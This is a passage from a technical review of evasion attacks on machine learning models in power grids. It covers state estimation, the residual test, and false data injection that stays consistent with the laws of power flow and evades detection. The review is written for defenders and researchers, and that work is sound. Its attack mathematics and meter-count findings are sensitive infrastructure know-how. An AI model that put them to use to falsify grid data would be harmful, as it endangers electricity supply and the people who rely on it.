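# Evasion attacks on machine learning in power systems: what makes the electrical grid a distinctive target

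## How a power grid runs on data, and what an evasion attack is

An evasion attack deliberately changes the input to a trained machine learning model so that its output is wrong. A power grid may use such a model, here called a learned component, to forecast demand, judge whether the grid could survive the loss of a line, look for falsified meter readings or choose a control action. The model's inputs come from meters spread over a large territory and from outside services such as weather forecasts. Its outputs affect decisions that operators and automatic systems make every few minutes or faster.

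### Why supply must match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so the power that generators supply has to match consumption plus losses at every moment. Any mismatch speeds up or slows down the generators. All the generators in an interconnected network turn in step, and their speed determines the frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and drops when supply falls short. In its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, compares frequency to the water level in a tank. Pumps must hold that level within tight limits while customers draw water.

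Small mismatches occur all the time, and much of the correction is automatic. Electric motors use less energy as the frequency drops, and governors on most generating units raise their output. Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre, then adjusts several power plants at once. If the frequency keeps falling, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to bring demand down to supply.

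These corrections cover only the gap between what happens and what the operator planned for. A large steam plant can need many hours to start, so operators decide in advance, usually the day before, which generators will run. This decision, called unit commitment, is based on a forecast of demand. Operators also need to know how much power is flowing where, so that they can get it to customers without overloading any line.

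### One reading on its way to a decision

Suppose a meter on a transmission line measures a flow of 412 megawatts. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, sends the value over a communication network to the control centre. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system there collects it along with readings from other substations, typically every four to six seconds. Some substations also have phasor measurement units, which report 30 to 60 times a second and share a precise clock.

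NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) briefly defines the programs that use the reading next. An energy management system (EMS) is the operator's set of monitoring and control software. The state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every bus, a node where lines, generators or customers connect. Contingency analysis uses that result to simulate failures, such as the loss of a line, and predict the conditions that would follow. Dispatch then sets each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost the network's limits allow.

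PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, uses software that solves for a new dispatch every five minutes. According to a manual revision by PJM (2016), the software uses the state estimator's output, the load forecast, generators' offers and other data. In training slides by PJM (2019), offers changed every minute, the estimated state every two minutes, and the load forecast every five minutes. A neural network produced the forecast, which covered the next six hours, and one dispatch case took about 70 seconds to solve. At that pace nobody can inspect readings one by one, so software has to do most of the checking.

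The dispatch program receives an estimate based partly on the 412-megawatt reading, rather than the reading itself. That estimate is part of what PJM (2022) calls in its tariff "a consistent representation of power flows on the network". Automatic generation control bypasses the estimator and uses measured frequency, plant output and flows on the lines to neighbouring areas. A demand or wind forecaster may take its weather data from an outside company. The check built into state estimation therefore covers only some of the data that learned components receive.

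Operators can lose the estimator for an hour without disaster. From 2018 to 2020, companies reported 103 losses of state estimation or contingency analysis to NERC, and no failure of EMS functions in those years led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers. But an operator can notice that a tool has stopped, whereas falsified data leave it running and displaying a wrong result.

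### State estimation and the residual test

Meter readings contain errors, and some meters fail. Transmission grid operators therefore collect more readings than they strictly need and use the extra ones to average out small errors and expose large ones.

Write $z$ for the list of $m$ readings and $s$ for the state of the grid, meaning the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus. A grid with $n$ buses has $2n-1$ unknowns: $n$ voltage magnitudes and $n-1$ angles, because one bus serves as the reference for the angles. A function $h$, which engineers build from the laws of power flow and the known layout of the network, gives the readings that perfect meters would show in any state. With $e$ for the measurement errors,

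$$z = h(s) + e.$$

The usual way to recover $s$, as Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, explain, is weighted least squares. The estimate $\hat{s}$ is the state with the smallest value of

$$J(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(s)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$, so that an accurate meter counts for more than a poor one. Because $h$ is nonlinear, the program has to approach the minimum step by step. Much research uses a linear approximation instead. Its name, the DC model, is confusing, since the grid it describes still carries alternating current. The model neglects the resistance of the lines, treats the angle differences between neighbouring buses as small and takes every voltage magnitude to be at its nominal value. Then $h(s)$ becomes $Hs$, with $H$ a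 fixed matrix, and the estimate follows in a single step:

$$\hat{s} = (H^{T} W H)^{-1} H^{T} W z,$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $1/\sigma_i^2$.

The residual of a reading is the difference between the reading and the value calculated from the estimate, $r_i = z_i - h_i(\hat{s})$. The residual test, also called bad data detection, raises an alarm if $J(\hat{s})$, the weighted sum of squared residuals, exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, $J(\hat{s})$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so the operator can pick a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. A further test looks for the faulty reading by dividing each residual by its expected spread. If the largest result is above a set limit, the test removes that reading and runs the estimation again.

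In a simple example, one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out, with no losses. The meters have a typical error of 1 megawatt and show 99 coming in and 61 and 40 going out, a disagreement of 2 megawatts. Least squares spreads the disagreement evenly, giving 99.67 in and 60.33 and 39.33 out, and the sum $J(\hat{s})$ is 1.33. With three readings and two unknowns, working meters would produce a sum above 6.6 only about one time in a hundred, so 1.33 does not trigger an alarm. If the incoming meter breaks and shows 130, the sum jumps to about 280 and triggers the alarm, but with only one spare reading the software cannot identify which of the three meters has failed.

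The test measures only how well the readings agree, so false readings that are consistent with the equations of power flow pass it. The test also needs that surplus of readings. The distribution networks that supply homes and shops have fewer meters, and Sayghe and colleagues note that some of these meters report every 15 minutes or less often. Operators fill the gaps with historical values or load forecasts, so an error in a forecast can become an error in the estimated state.

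### The learned components

Grid operators cannot predict tomorrow's demand from physical equations, and they may not have time to simulate a long list of possible failures. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the difficulty of modelling the system and the need for real-time answers as the main reasons for using machine learning in grid operation. The machine learning components fall into four groups.

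Forecasting is the most familiar. The neural network behind PJM's five-minute load forecast is an example, and others predict wind or solar output.

Classification and security assessment models label a signal or a condition of the grid. For instance, the European iTesla project developed a toolbox that uses decision trees, a simple kind of learned classifier, to assess whether the transmission system would remain stable after a disturbance. A trained tree does this far faster than a full simulation.

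A third group detects false data. A learned detector may be a neural network that receives the same readings as the state estimator and labels the whole set as normal or false. It is meant to catch false data that the residual test misses.

In control, the model's output is an action. One example is a controller that decides how much load to shed when voltages sag. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulator that returns a numerical reward.

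Errors are much easier to correct in some of these uses than in others. An operator can often compensate for a bad day-ahead forecast the next morning by running reserve plants, at extra cost. A missed detection leaves people working with wrong information about the grid, perhaps for hours. A controller may switch equipment before anyone has checked its decision.

### Two ways to define an evasion attack

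Training a model means choosing its internal parameters so that its errors on a set of examples are small. For a trained model $f$ and an input $x$, the loss $L$ measures how far $f(x)$ is from the correct output $y$. Training adjusts the parameters and holds the data fixed. As Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) observe in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, an evasion attacker instead leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large.

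The difference between the true input and the altered one is the perturbation, $r$. Researchers commonly define the attacker's problem in one of two ways. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the output:

$$\min_{r} \ \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) \neq f(x).$$

The alternative is to set a limit $\delta$ on the perturbation and find the largest error within it:

$$\max_{r} \ L\big(f(x + r),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \leq \delta.$$

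When a security classifier correctly labels the present condition of the grid as unsafe, the smallest-perturbation form gives the least falsification that would change the label to safe. This minimum also measures robustness, because the larger it is, the more an attacker has to change. The form is awkward for a forecaster, since almost any change in the input shifts the forecast a little, so the largest-error form fits better. It gives how many megawatts an attacker could push the forecast off by while changing each temperature in the input by, say, no more than one degree.

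The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the altered entries, which on a grid are the readings an attacker would have to falsify. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one entry. A perturbation can be small by one norm and large by the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on very few entries may have to change each so much that it leaves its physical range. A voltage at twice its normal value is easier to notice than one odd pixel in the corner of a photograph. In image recognition, "small" usually means that a person would not see the change. On a grid, the change has to get past both the operator and the automatic checks.

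An evasion attack alters the live data a trained model receives and leaves the model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, and the operator unknowingly trains a faulty model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning as an attack on AI during training and evasion as an attack on AI in use. The attacker needs access to stored records for poisoning and to live data for evasion. In practice, an evasion attack can also poison the model, because a false reading saved in the archive may be used in the next round of training.

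False data injection overlaps with evasion but has a different target. The attacker falsifies meter readings to mislead state estimation, a calculation that in its standard form contains no trained model. Where an operator adds a learned detector, the same false readings must both mislead the estimator and evade the detector.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how the output responds to each input. Few outsiders would have that knowledge, but researchers assume it because, as NIST explains, it tests a system against the worst case. An attack can fail even with full knowledge, because the optimisation problems above are hard to solve exactly and attackers rely on approximations.

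In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's parameters but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. NIST is referring to models that can be queried through an ordinary user interface, such as one from a cloud provider. A model inside a control room would not normally have such an interface, although Zhang and colleagues warn that power companies might outsource the training of complicated models to public cloud platforms.

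An attacker who cannot query the model can build a surrogate, an imitation trained on the same or similar data. Because the attacker knows all the surrogate's parameters, they can use it to find a perturbation that misleads it, then apply that perturbation to the real model's input. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Keeping the model secret therefore offers little protection if suitable grid data are easy to obtain.

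The attacker also has to know which grid readings the model receives. To make the false readings consistent with one another, the attacker needs to know the network's layout and electrical properties as well. This knowledge is harder to get than a photograph, since the readings come from scattered meters and the list of a model's inputs may be confidential. Most research assumes the attacker has it anyway. Zhang and colleagues cite eleven studies that assume complete knowledge of the power system and the model's input, and only four that assume limited knowledge. In an attack that researchers describe as black-box, the attacker may therefore have complete knowledge of the grid without knowing the model's parameters.

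The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs as well as clean ones, each with its correct answer. With $\theta$ for the parameters, it puts the attacker's largest-error problem inside the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\| \leq \delta} L\big(f_\theta(x + r),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training examples. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, but it takes more computation and usually costs some accuracy on clean data. For a grid operator that loss is a real objection. A less accurate load forecast costs money every day, whether or not an attack ever comes.

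### From images to the grid

In 2004, researchers showed that altered messages could get past spam filters. The modern study of evasion grew out of image recognition, where work from 2013 onwards showed that changes too slight for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. Research on these attacks extended to power systems in 2018, when Chen and colleagues simulated attacks on one model that classifies voltage disturbances and another that forecasts a building's electricity use.

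Evasion attacks work differently on a grid than on images or video. The laws of power flow tie meter readings to one another, whereas a pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours. Most quantities on a grid also change gradually, without the abrupt cuts between scenes that a video can have. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to respect the physics, escape the error checks, act in time and also affect the running of the grid, because an attack that fools a model without changing operations achieves little. These conditions seem to make attacks harder, but the grid must also balance at every moment, and its software turns new data into new instructions within minutes. The question is which features of the grid make evasion attacks easier, which make them harder, and which make successful ones more damaging.

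## What the laws of power flow allow false readings to look like

False readings pass the residual test if they are consistent with one another under the equations of power flow. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) described the alterations that keep readings consistent in the DC model, the linear approximation of power flow, and proved that the residual test cannot detect them. Readings altered this way are known as consistent false data.

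### Why the residual does not change

Write $a$ for the list of changes to the $m$ readings, with a zero for each meter that the attacker leaves alone. The control centre receives $z + a$ instead of $z$. The theorem covers every change of the form

$$a = Hc,$$

where $H$ is the matrix that turns a state of the grid into meter readings, and $c$ is any list of changes to that state. The least-squares estimate is linear in the readings, so adding $Hc$ to the readings adds exactly $c$ to the estimate:

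$$(H^{T} W H)^{-1} H^{T} W (z + Hc) = \hat{s} + c.$$

The residual with the false readings is then

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{s} + c) = z - H\hat{s},$$

which is the same as before. If the true readings pass the test, so do the false ones.

The attack leaves the residual unchanged because $Hc$ is the change that untampered meters would show if the voltage angles really moved by $c$. The residual measures only the part of the readings that no state of the grid could produce, and $Hc$ has no such part. A stricter threshold would not help the operator, because the attack adds nothing to the sum that the test compares with it. The follow-up test that looks for a faulty meter uses the same residuals, so it misses the attack too. The theorem also puts no limit on the size of $c$.

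For the full nonlinear model, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives the equivalent change to the readings as $a = h(\hat{s} + c) - h(\hat{s})$. This change depends on the estimated state $\hat{s}$, so the attacker has to know the grid's present state as well as its layout. In the DC model, the same $a$ works whatever the state.

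### Three buses and three meters

Take three buses joined in a triangle by lines of equal reactance $x$. Reactance is the property of a line that opposes alternating current. In the DC model, the flow on a line is the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by the reactance:

$$P_{12} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{x}, \qquad P_{23} = \frac{\theta_2 - \theta_3}{x}, \qquad P_{13} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_3}{x}.$$

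Adding the first two equations gives the third, so $P_{13} = P_{12} + P_{23}$ in every possible state. Suppose the true flows are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in units of 100 megawatts, and each meter has a typical error of 0.01. Two readings are enough to find the two unknown angles, so one of the three is spare. As in the earlier substation example, the alarm goes off when the weighted sum of squared residuals $J$ exceeds 6.6.

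| Change to the readings | $P_{12}$ | $P_{23}$ | $P_{13}$ | Mismatch | Residual on each meter | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $P_{13}$ up by 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75 |
| $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ up by 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three up by 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75 |
| $P_{12}$ and $P_{23}$ up, $P_{13}$ down by 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 675 |

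(The table gives mismatches and residuals as absolute values.) When the attacker raises only $P_{13}$, least squares spreads the mismatch of 0.15 evenly over the three meters and the alarm goes off. When the attacker raises $P_{23}$ as well, the total falsification doubles, but the residual is zero. The three readings are then consistent with a grid in which bus 3 draws 110 megawatts instead of 80 and buses 1 and 2 each supply 15 megawatts more.

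More meters make the attack harder. Suppose each bus also has a meter for the power entering or leaving the grid there. The false readings about bus 3 now conflict with three more readings, so the attacker has to alter those too. In this six-meter grid, any change consistent with the laws of power flow alters at least five of the six readings.

### What the attacker must know and reach

The proof assumes that the attacker knows $H$ and can alter the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version under the same title, explain why neither is easy. $H$ depends on which lines are in service, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centres have this information. Many meters are in physically protected substations. They also warn that false data built on the DC model may have limited impact on large grids, where the approximation is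 less accurate, and that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

An attacker who controls more meters than the grid has spare readings can always produce some false data consistent with the laws of power flow, whichever meters they are. On a well-metered grid, that takes many meters. Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers with fewer meters on standard test systems of 9 to 300 buses. Attackers who controlled a random set of meters needed 30 to 70% of the system's meters for a reasonable chance of success. With 30%, the chance was about 0.6 on the 300-bus system but only 0.1 on the 118-bus system.

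Attackers who could choose their meters needed far fewer. On every test system, four meters were enough to cause an undetected error somewhere, because each bus connects directly to only a few others and most entries of $H$ are therefore zero. A bus at the end of a single line should require four meters: one at each end of the line to measure flow, and one at each of the two buses to measure the power entering or leaving there. An error at such a bus may matter little to the rest of the grid. An attacker needed at most 27 of the 300-bus system's 1,122 meters to put a specific error into any one chosen angle.

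The same algebra shows that a defender can rule out every consistent attack by protecting a set of meters that determines the state on its own, because any change of state would then alter at least one protected reading. Two of the three meters are enough in the triangle, while the 300-bus system would need about 300, more than a quarter of its total.

Another defence is to change $H$. Some lines have devices that adjust their reactance, and Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor use them for moving-target defence, so that the attacker's copy of $H$ goes out of date. In the triangle, suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 1–3 by 20% and the attacker, unaware of this, still adds 0.15 to $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$. If the readings are otherwise exact, $J$ is 2.6, too low to trigger the alarm. With a 50% increase, $J$ is 13, which triggers it. The example agrees with their finding that this defence,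 used alone, needs large changes in reactance, which make the grid more expensive to run.

### Why the simplest image attack fails the test

The fast gradient sign method is among the simplest attacks on image classifiers. It changes every pixel by the same amount $e$, up or down, depending on which direction increases the model's loss. Applied to the triangle, it changes the mismatch $P_{12} + P_{23} - P_{13}$ by

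$$\pm e \pm e \pm e,$$

which can never be zero, because three odd numbers cannot add up to an even one. Of the eight possible combinations of signs, six produce a mismatch of $e$ and two a mismatch of $3e$.

A small enough mismatch still passes the residual test, which has to allow for ordinary meter errors. If the readings are otherwise exact, the method avoids setting off the alarm with $e$ up to about 0.044 in the six better cases and about 0.015 in the other two. The consistent attack changed two readings by 0.15 and could have changed them by much more, because the test limits the size of only inconsistent changes.

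An attacker can also combine false readings that fit the laws of power flow with an inconsistent part small enough to pass as meter error. Liu and colleagues calculated how large an error in the estimated state this tolerance permits when the attacker controls up to a tenth of the meters, chosen at random. The average maximum was more than ten times as large on the 300-bus system as on the 9-bus system.

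The argument about odd numbers does not apply to every equation on a real grid. Where four flows of equal weight have to balance, some combinations of changes of equal size cancel out. But a large grid has hundreds of such equations, with unequal reactances, and the signs of the changes in an attack depend on the model rather than on these equations, so the changes would satisfy them all only by luck. Simulations of grid detectors have measured how often image-style attacks fail.

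### How grid data differ from images

Zhang and colleagues list five differences between an image and the input to a machine learning model used on the grid. The last column of the table below adds what each difference means for an attacker.

| | Image | Grid data | Consequence for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each input | Every pixel has the same meaning | Readings stand for different physical quantities | A change that is trivial for one reading may be impossible for another |
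| Correlation | No physical law links the pixels | Power flow equations link the readings | Altering one reading usually means altering others |
| Change over time | Abrupt when the scene changes | Slow, because of mechanical inertia | A sudden false jump may attract attention |
| Range | Fixed, for example 0 to 255 | Varies with season, schedule and operating condition | A value that is normal at one hour may look wrong at another |
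| Access | The attacker usually has the whole image | Readings come from scattered meters | The attacker may have only part of the input |

The correlation between readings matters most in theory, since it leads to the theorem about $a = Hc$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it by contrast with a photograph of a red traffic light, 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, which a classifier takes for green after one pixel is changed. Changing one reading on a grid would normally make it conflict with the others. But where the grid has no spare readings, an attacker can alter a meter without contradicting any other, which is one reason false readings are harder to detect in thinly metered distribution networks.

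Inertia is a weaker obstacle than the table suggests. Heavy rotating generators keep the frequency from jumping, and the total demand of a large region changes smoothly. But the flow on a line can change within a fraction of a second when a breaker opens nearby. Models that classify disturbances normally receive such jumps as input, so an attacker does not have to keep false readings smooth. The grid's varying operating range can also help an attacker, because there are more conditions that false readings can imitate.

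From these differences Zhang and colleagues derive the four demands on an attack mentioned earlier: stealth, timeliness, physical consistency and impact.

When the model under attack is a learned detector, stealthy readings must pass both the detector and the residual test, which Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor regard as a key difference from image attacks. Physical consistency overlaps with stealth but also requires readings to respect equipment limits. False readings can satisfy every power flow equation and still show a generator producing more than its maximum output. The residual test does not check such limits, but an operator or a simple range check might catch the violation.

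The time an attacker has depends on how often the model receives new data. An attacker who has to calculate a perturbation for each new set of readings has a few seconds with SCADA and 17 to 33 milliseconds with phasor measurement units. The calculation takes longer when it has to satisfy more physical conditions, so making the false readings more consistent makes them harder to deliver on time.

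An attack on the grid needs to have impact, meaning an effect on how the grid runs, whereas the goal in most image research is a wrong label. Impact conflicts with stealth, because a larger falsification of the grid's state can do more damage but is also more likely to look implausible to an operator.

### Does physics protect the model?

The laws of power flow rule out most alterations, but how much this protects a learned component depends on the model. Restricting the perturbation to the form $Hc$ cannot raise the largest error an attacker can cause within a given size limit, but it may leave that error unchanged.

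In the triangle, requiring a perturbation to be consistent can weaken an attack slightly or block it entirely, depending on the model. A linear model's output here is a weighted sum of the three readings. If all the weights are 1, the best consistent perturbation shifts the output by 94% as much as the best unrestricted perturbation of the same Euclidean length. If the weights are 1, 1 and −1, the output is the mismatch itself, so no consistent perturbation can shift it. For a linear model with weights in a random direction, on a grid with 1,122 readings and 300 unknowns, the attacker would keep roughly half of the unrestricted effect. Doubling the perturbation would make up for the loss, and the readings would still pass the residual test.

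Neural networks are not linear, so the question needs experiments. Two of the most careful come from computer security and contain no grid data. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers of network traffic with classifiers of images. Network traffic must follow certain rules; for instance, a connection that uses one protocol cannot carry flags that belong to another. The team extracted such rules from the data and built attacks that obeyed them. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, a rate comparable to that on images. Even when the attacker could alter only five randomly chosen features out of 41, the attack worked almost half the time. The team concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust".

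A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They again used network traffic, along with data on phishing websites. They first ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps, ignoring the rules. Up to 82% of the altered inputs broke at least one rule. The team then tried to repair these inputs to make them obey the rules, which restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy.

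Some of that gain comes from the scoring, because the team counted inputs that still broke a rule after the repair as correctly classified. This makes sense for a system that can discard a suspicious connection. But a grid operator who discards a reading knows less about the grid, so even a detected attack can do harm. The team also designed an attack that alters one feature at a time and is better suited to the rules. They could make nearly all of its outputs valid. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rules stop many attacks that ignore them, but they reduce an attacker's success much less when the attacker accounts for them from the start.

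It is unclear how far this carries over to grids. The rules of network traffic mostly restrict which values can occur together, whereas a grid's readings must satisfy hundreds of equations at once. The traffic classifiers were also poor even on clean data, with about 77% accuracy in the 2020 study, and changing three features was sometimes enough to make them misclassify most inputs.

Zhang and colleagues cite a study of learned security assessment for power grids in which the constraints of power balance, power limits and the residual test made the model more robust. They infer that an attacker needs more effort, and may fail if some readings cannot be altered. The same review describes work by Venzke and colleagues, who formally verified similar models and found that power balance made no difference once they had included the limits on generation and load. Physical constraints seem to give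 some protection, but which ones do so may vary between models.

### A power grid and a water treatment plant

Many kinds of infrastructure obey physical laws and have scattered sensors, so some of what protects or exposes a grid may not be unique to grids. In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked machine-learning detectors for a simulated power grid and for a water treatment plant under the same assumptions, which allows the two to be compared.

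The grid was a 39-bus test system with flow readings from its 46 lines. The attacker began with consistent false data and added a perturbation to make the detector label the data normal. The perturbation also had the form $Hc$, and the sum of two consistent changes is consistent, so the result still passed the residual test. The water data came from a scaled-down but working treatment plant with 25 sensors. In the black-box setting, the attacker used a surrogate model and did not know the readings of meters they did not control.

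| | Power grid | Water treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings the attacker altered | 10, 13 or 15 | 2, 5 or 7 |
| Detector accuracy before the attack | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy under black-box attack | 14.4%, 4.3% or 28.1% | 1.3%, 2.3% or 1.1% |
| Average time to calculate the perturbation | 0.13 to 0.21 seconds | 0.02 to 0.45 seconds |

The attacks were effective on both systems, even though the false readings had to obey the laws of power flow. Altering more readings did not reliably improve evasion, because each additional reading added more equations to satisfy. The calculations would be fast enough for SCADA data, but they take several times too long for an attacker who has to respond to each report from a phasor measurement unit.

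Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which a neural network learned the physical relations from normal data instead of taking them from the equations. On the grid, its examples evaded the learned detector every time, but more than 90% of them broke the physical constraints, and the residual test would have removed them. The network's approximation of the physics was not accurate enough, which casts doubt on the study's assumption that an attacker could estimate the relations between the compromised meters by watching their readings. Liu and colleagues were more cautious about how easily an outsider could learn $H$.

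The grid in the experiment also had few meters. It had 46 readings to determine 38 unknown angles, which left only eight to spare, so if the estimator had no other data, an attacker who controlled any nine meters could have made a consistent change to the readings. With meters at both ends of every line and at every bus, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the same grid would have 93 spare readings, and ten compromised meters would often allow no consistent change. A weakness of the water experiment is that the abnormal data used to train and test its detector were normal readings with random noise added, which may be easier to disguise than the traces of a real attack.

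Most of the attacker's difficulties were the same for the power grid and the water plant. The sensors are far apart, an attacker is unlikely to control them all, new readings arrive at fixed intervals, and error checks enforce physical relations. The main difference was that these relations were exact equations for the grid but inequalities for the water plant, where one flow could not exceed another upstream and two other pairs of flows had to agree within a margin.

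An inequality leaves an attacker more freedom than an equation. If the flow in a pipe only has to be at least the sum of the flows in two branches, the attacker can change all three readings slightly in any direction, as long as there is some slack. On a grid, power cannot accumulate at a bus, so the flows must balance at every moment, and the attacker's changes must preserve that balance to be consistent. The grid detectors kept somewhat more of their accuracy than the water detectors, which fits this explanation, but the models, sensors and numbers of altered readings also differed. The difference between equations and inequalities is also smaller in practice, because allowing for meter errors turns each equation into a narrow range of acceptable values.

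## Why models trained on grid data are sensitive to small changes

A model can tolerate ordinary meter noise and still give a wrong answer when an attacker makes changes no larger than that noise. The basic reason is arithmetic and applies to images as well as grids. Grid data add two more problems. The most important conditions are rare, and the grid keeps changing after training.

### Noise cancels out, attacks add up

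Take a model that calculates a score from 100 inputs,

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i,$$

and labels the grid safe if the score is positive. Every weight $w_i$ is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each input moves by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by

$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.01.$$

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the rest, or do the reverse. The effects on the score then all add up, changing it by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. This is ten times the typical change from random errors of the same size, and with $n$ inputs the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$.

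Suppose the true score is 0.05. Random changes of 0.01 per input would turn it negative less than once in a million tries, but aligned changes of just over 0.005 would do so every time. A developer who tests the model on noisy data will therefore find it almost perfectly reliable without learning anything about its resistance to an attack.

The ratio reaches $\sqrt{n}$ only if the weights are equal in size. If one weight dominates, an attack shifts the score little more than noise does. The shift also depends on how many inputs the attacker can alter. With ten of the 100, aligned changes of 0.01 shift the score by only 0.01, as much as noise on all the inputs. The scattered meters of a grid therefore offer some protection against small changes, but less against consistent false data, which can be large.

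Many neural networks are linear in pieces, though not overall. Their neurons typically apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Close enough to almost any input, such a network behaves like the linear score above. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* that a single perturbation, calculated in advance, could make a classifier of voltage and current disturbances mislabel most signals. In a linear model, the most damaging direction of change is the same for every input, so their result suggests that much of the weakness lay in the classifier rather than in particular signals.

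The number of inputs cannot fully explain this sensitivity. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) examined classifiers that label a grid as secure or insecure. The least robust classifier had only 29 inputs, for which $\sqrt{n}$ is about 5. It was also the least accurate on clean data, which suggests that its training examples contributed to its sensitivity.

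### What grid data add

Serious faults and attacks are rare in operators' archives, so researchers simulate much of their training data and have to decide which conditions to include. For a 14-bus test system, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis simulated 10,000 evenly spaced combinations of generator outputs, of which 1.36% were safe. The resulting classifier was 99.8% accurate, but labelling every condition unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate. The classifier mislabelled three of the 15 safe conditions in the test set. A working grid's archive would normally have the opposite imbalance, because operators avoid unsafe conditions.

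With more inputs, samples spread over the whole range of conditions may include no safe ones, as happened with the 29-input classifier for a 162-bus system. The researchers first had to rule out conditions that could not be safe, which left less than a billionth of the original volume, and then concentrated their samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Even with more than 121,000 examples in the dataset, the classifier was only 90.5% accurate and labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test conditions as safe. Where examples are sparse, many different boundaries fit them equally well, and training may produce a wrong one.

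Demand and generation also drift. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared models that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator outputs that keep every flow and voltage within its limits. On a 118-bus system, the prediction error of the top-ranked model for the full nonlinear problem rose from 0.306% to 87.063% under heavy load and congestion, with no attacker involved. If a model fails this badly in unfamiliar conditions, an attacker may only need to make the grid look heavily loaded, rather than tune a perturbation to the model.

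When a line goes out of service, the same generation and demand produce different flows, so a relation that the model learned may no longer hold. The 118-bus system has 186 lines, so it has 186 possible layouts with one line out and 17,205 with two. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that an electricity price forecaster with excellent accuracy over time may fail during congestion if it does not account for the network's layout. Image classifiers have no close equivalent to this problem, because closing a road does not change how a traffic light looks.

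### Impossible inputs and rare inputs

A perturbation of the meter readings can be split into two parts,

$$r = Hc + q,$$

where $Hc$ is consistent with the laws of power flow and $q$ is not. A learned component may respond to both parts, but the residual depends only on $q$. This leaves the model with two weaknesses, and the residual test covers only one of them.

The first is a weakness to physically impossible inputs. In the triangle of three lines, true readings always satisfy $P_{12} + P_{23} - P_{13} = 0$. Adding any multiple $k$ of the left-hand side to a linear model's score therefore changes none of its outputs on clean examples, so noise-free training data do not determine $k$. If $k$ is 5 after training, a mismatch of 0.04 shifts the score by 0.2, and a mismatch of that size passes the residual test in the triangle example.

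Larger mismatches set off the alarm. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe an image-style attack on a learned detector that triggered the alarm before it succeeded often enough to be useful. A developer can go further by giving the model flows recalculated from the estimated state, which always obey the power-flow equations. Neither measure protects weather data or other inputs that bypass the estimator.

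The other weakness is to conditions that are physically possible but rare in training. In one safe condition of the 14-bus system, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis lowered the output of four generators by 0.5% of each one's range. The grid was still safe, but the classifier labelled it unsafe. Because the altered condition was physically possible, false readings that imitated it would have had a residual of zero, and the residual test would not have caught them. This error was a false alarm, which might lead an operator to pay for unnecessary precautions, but labelling an unsafe condition safe would be worse.

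### Proving how far an input can move

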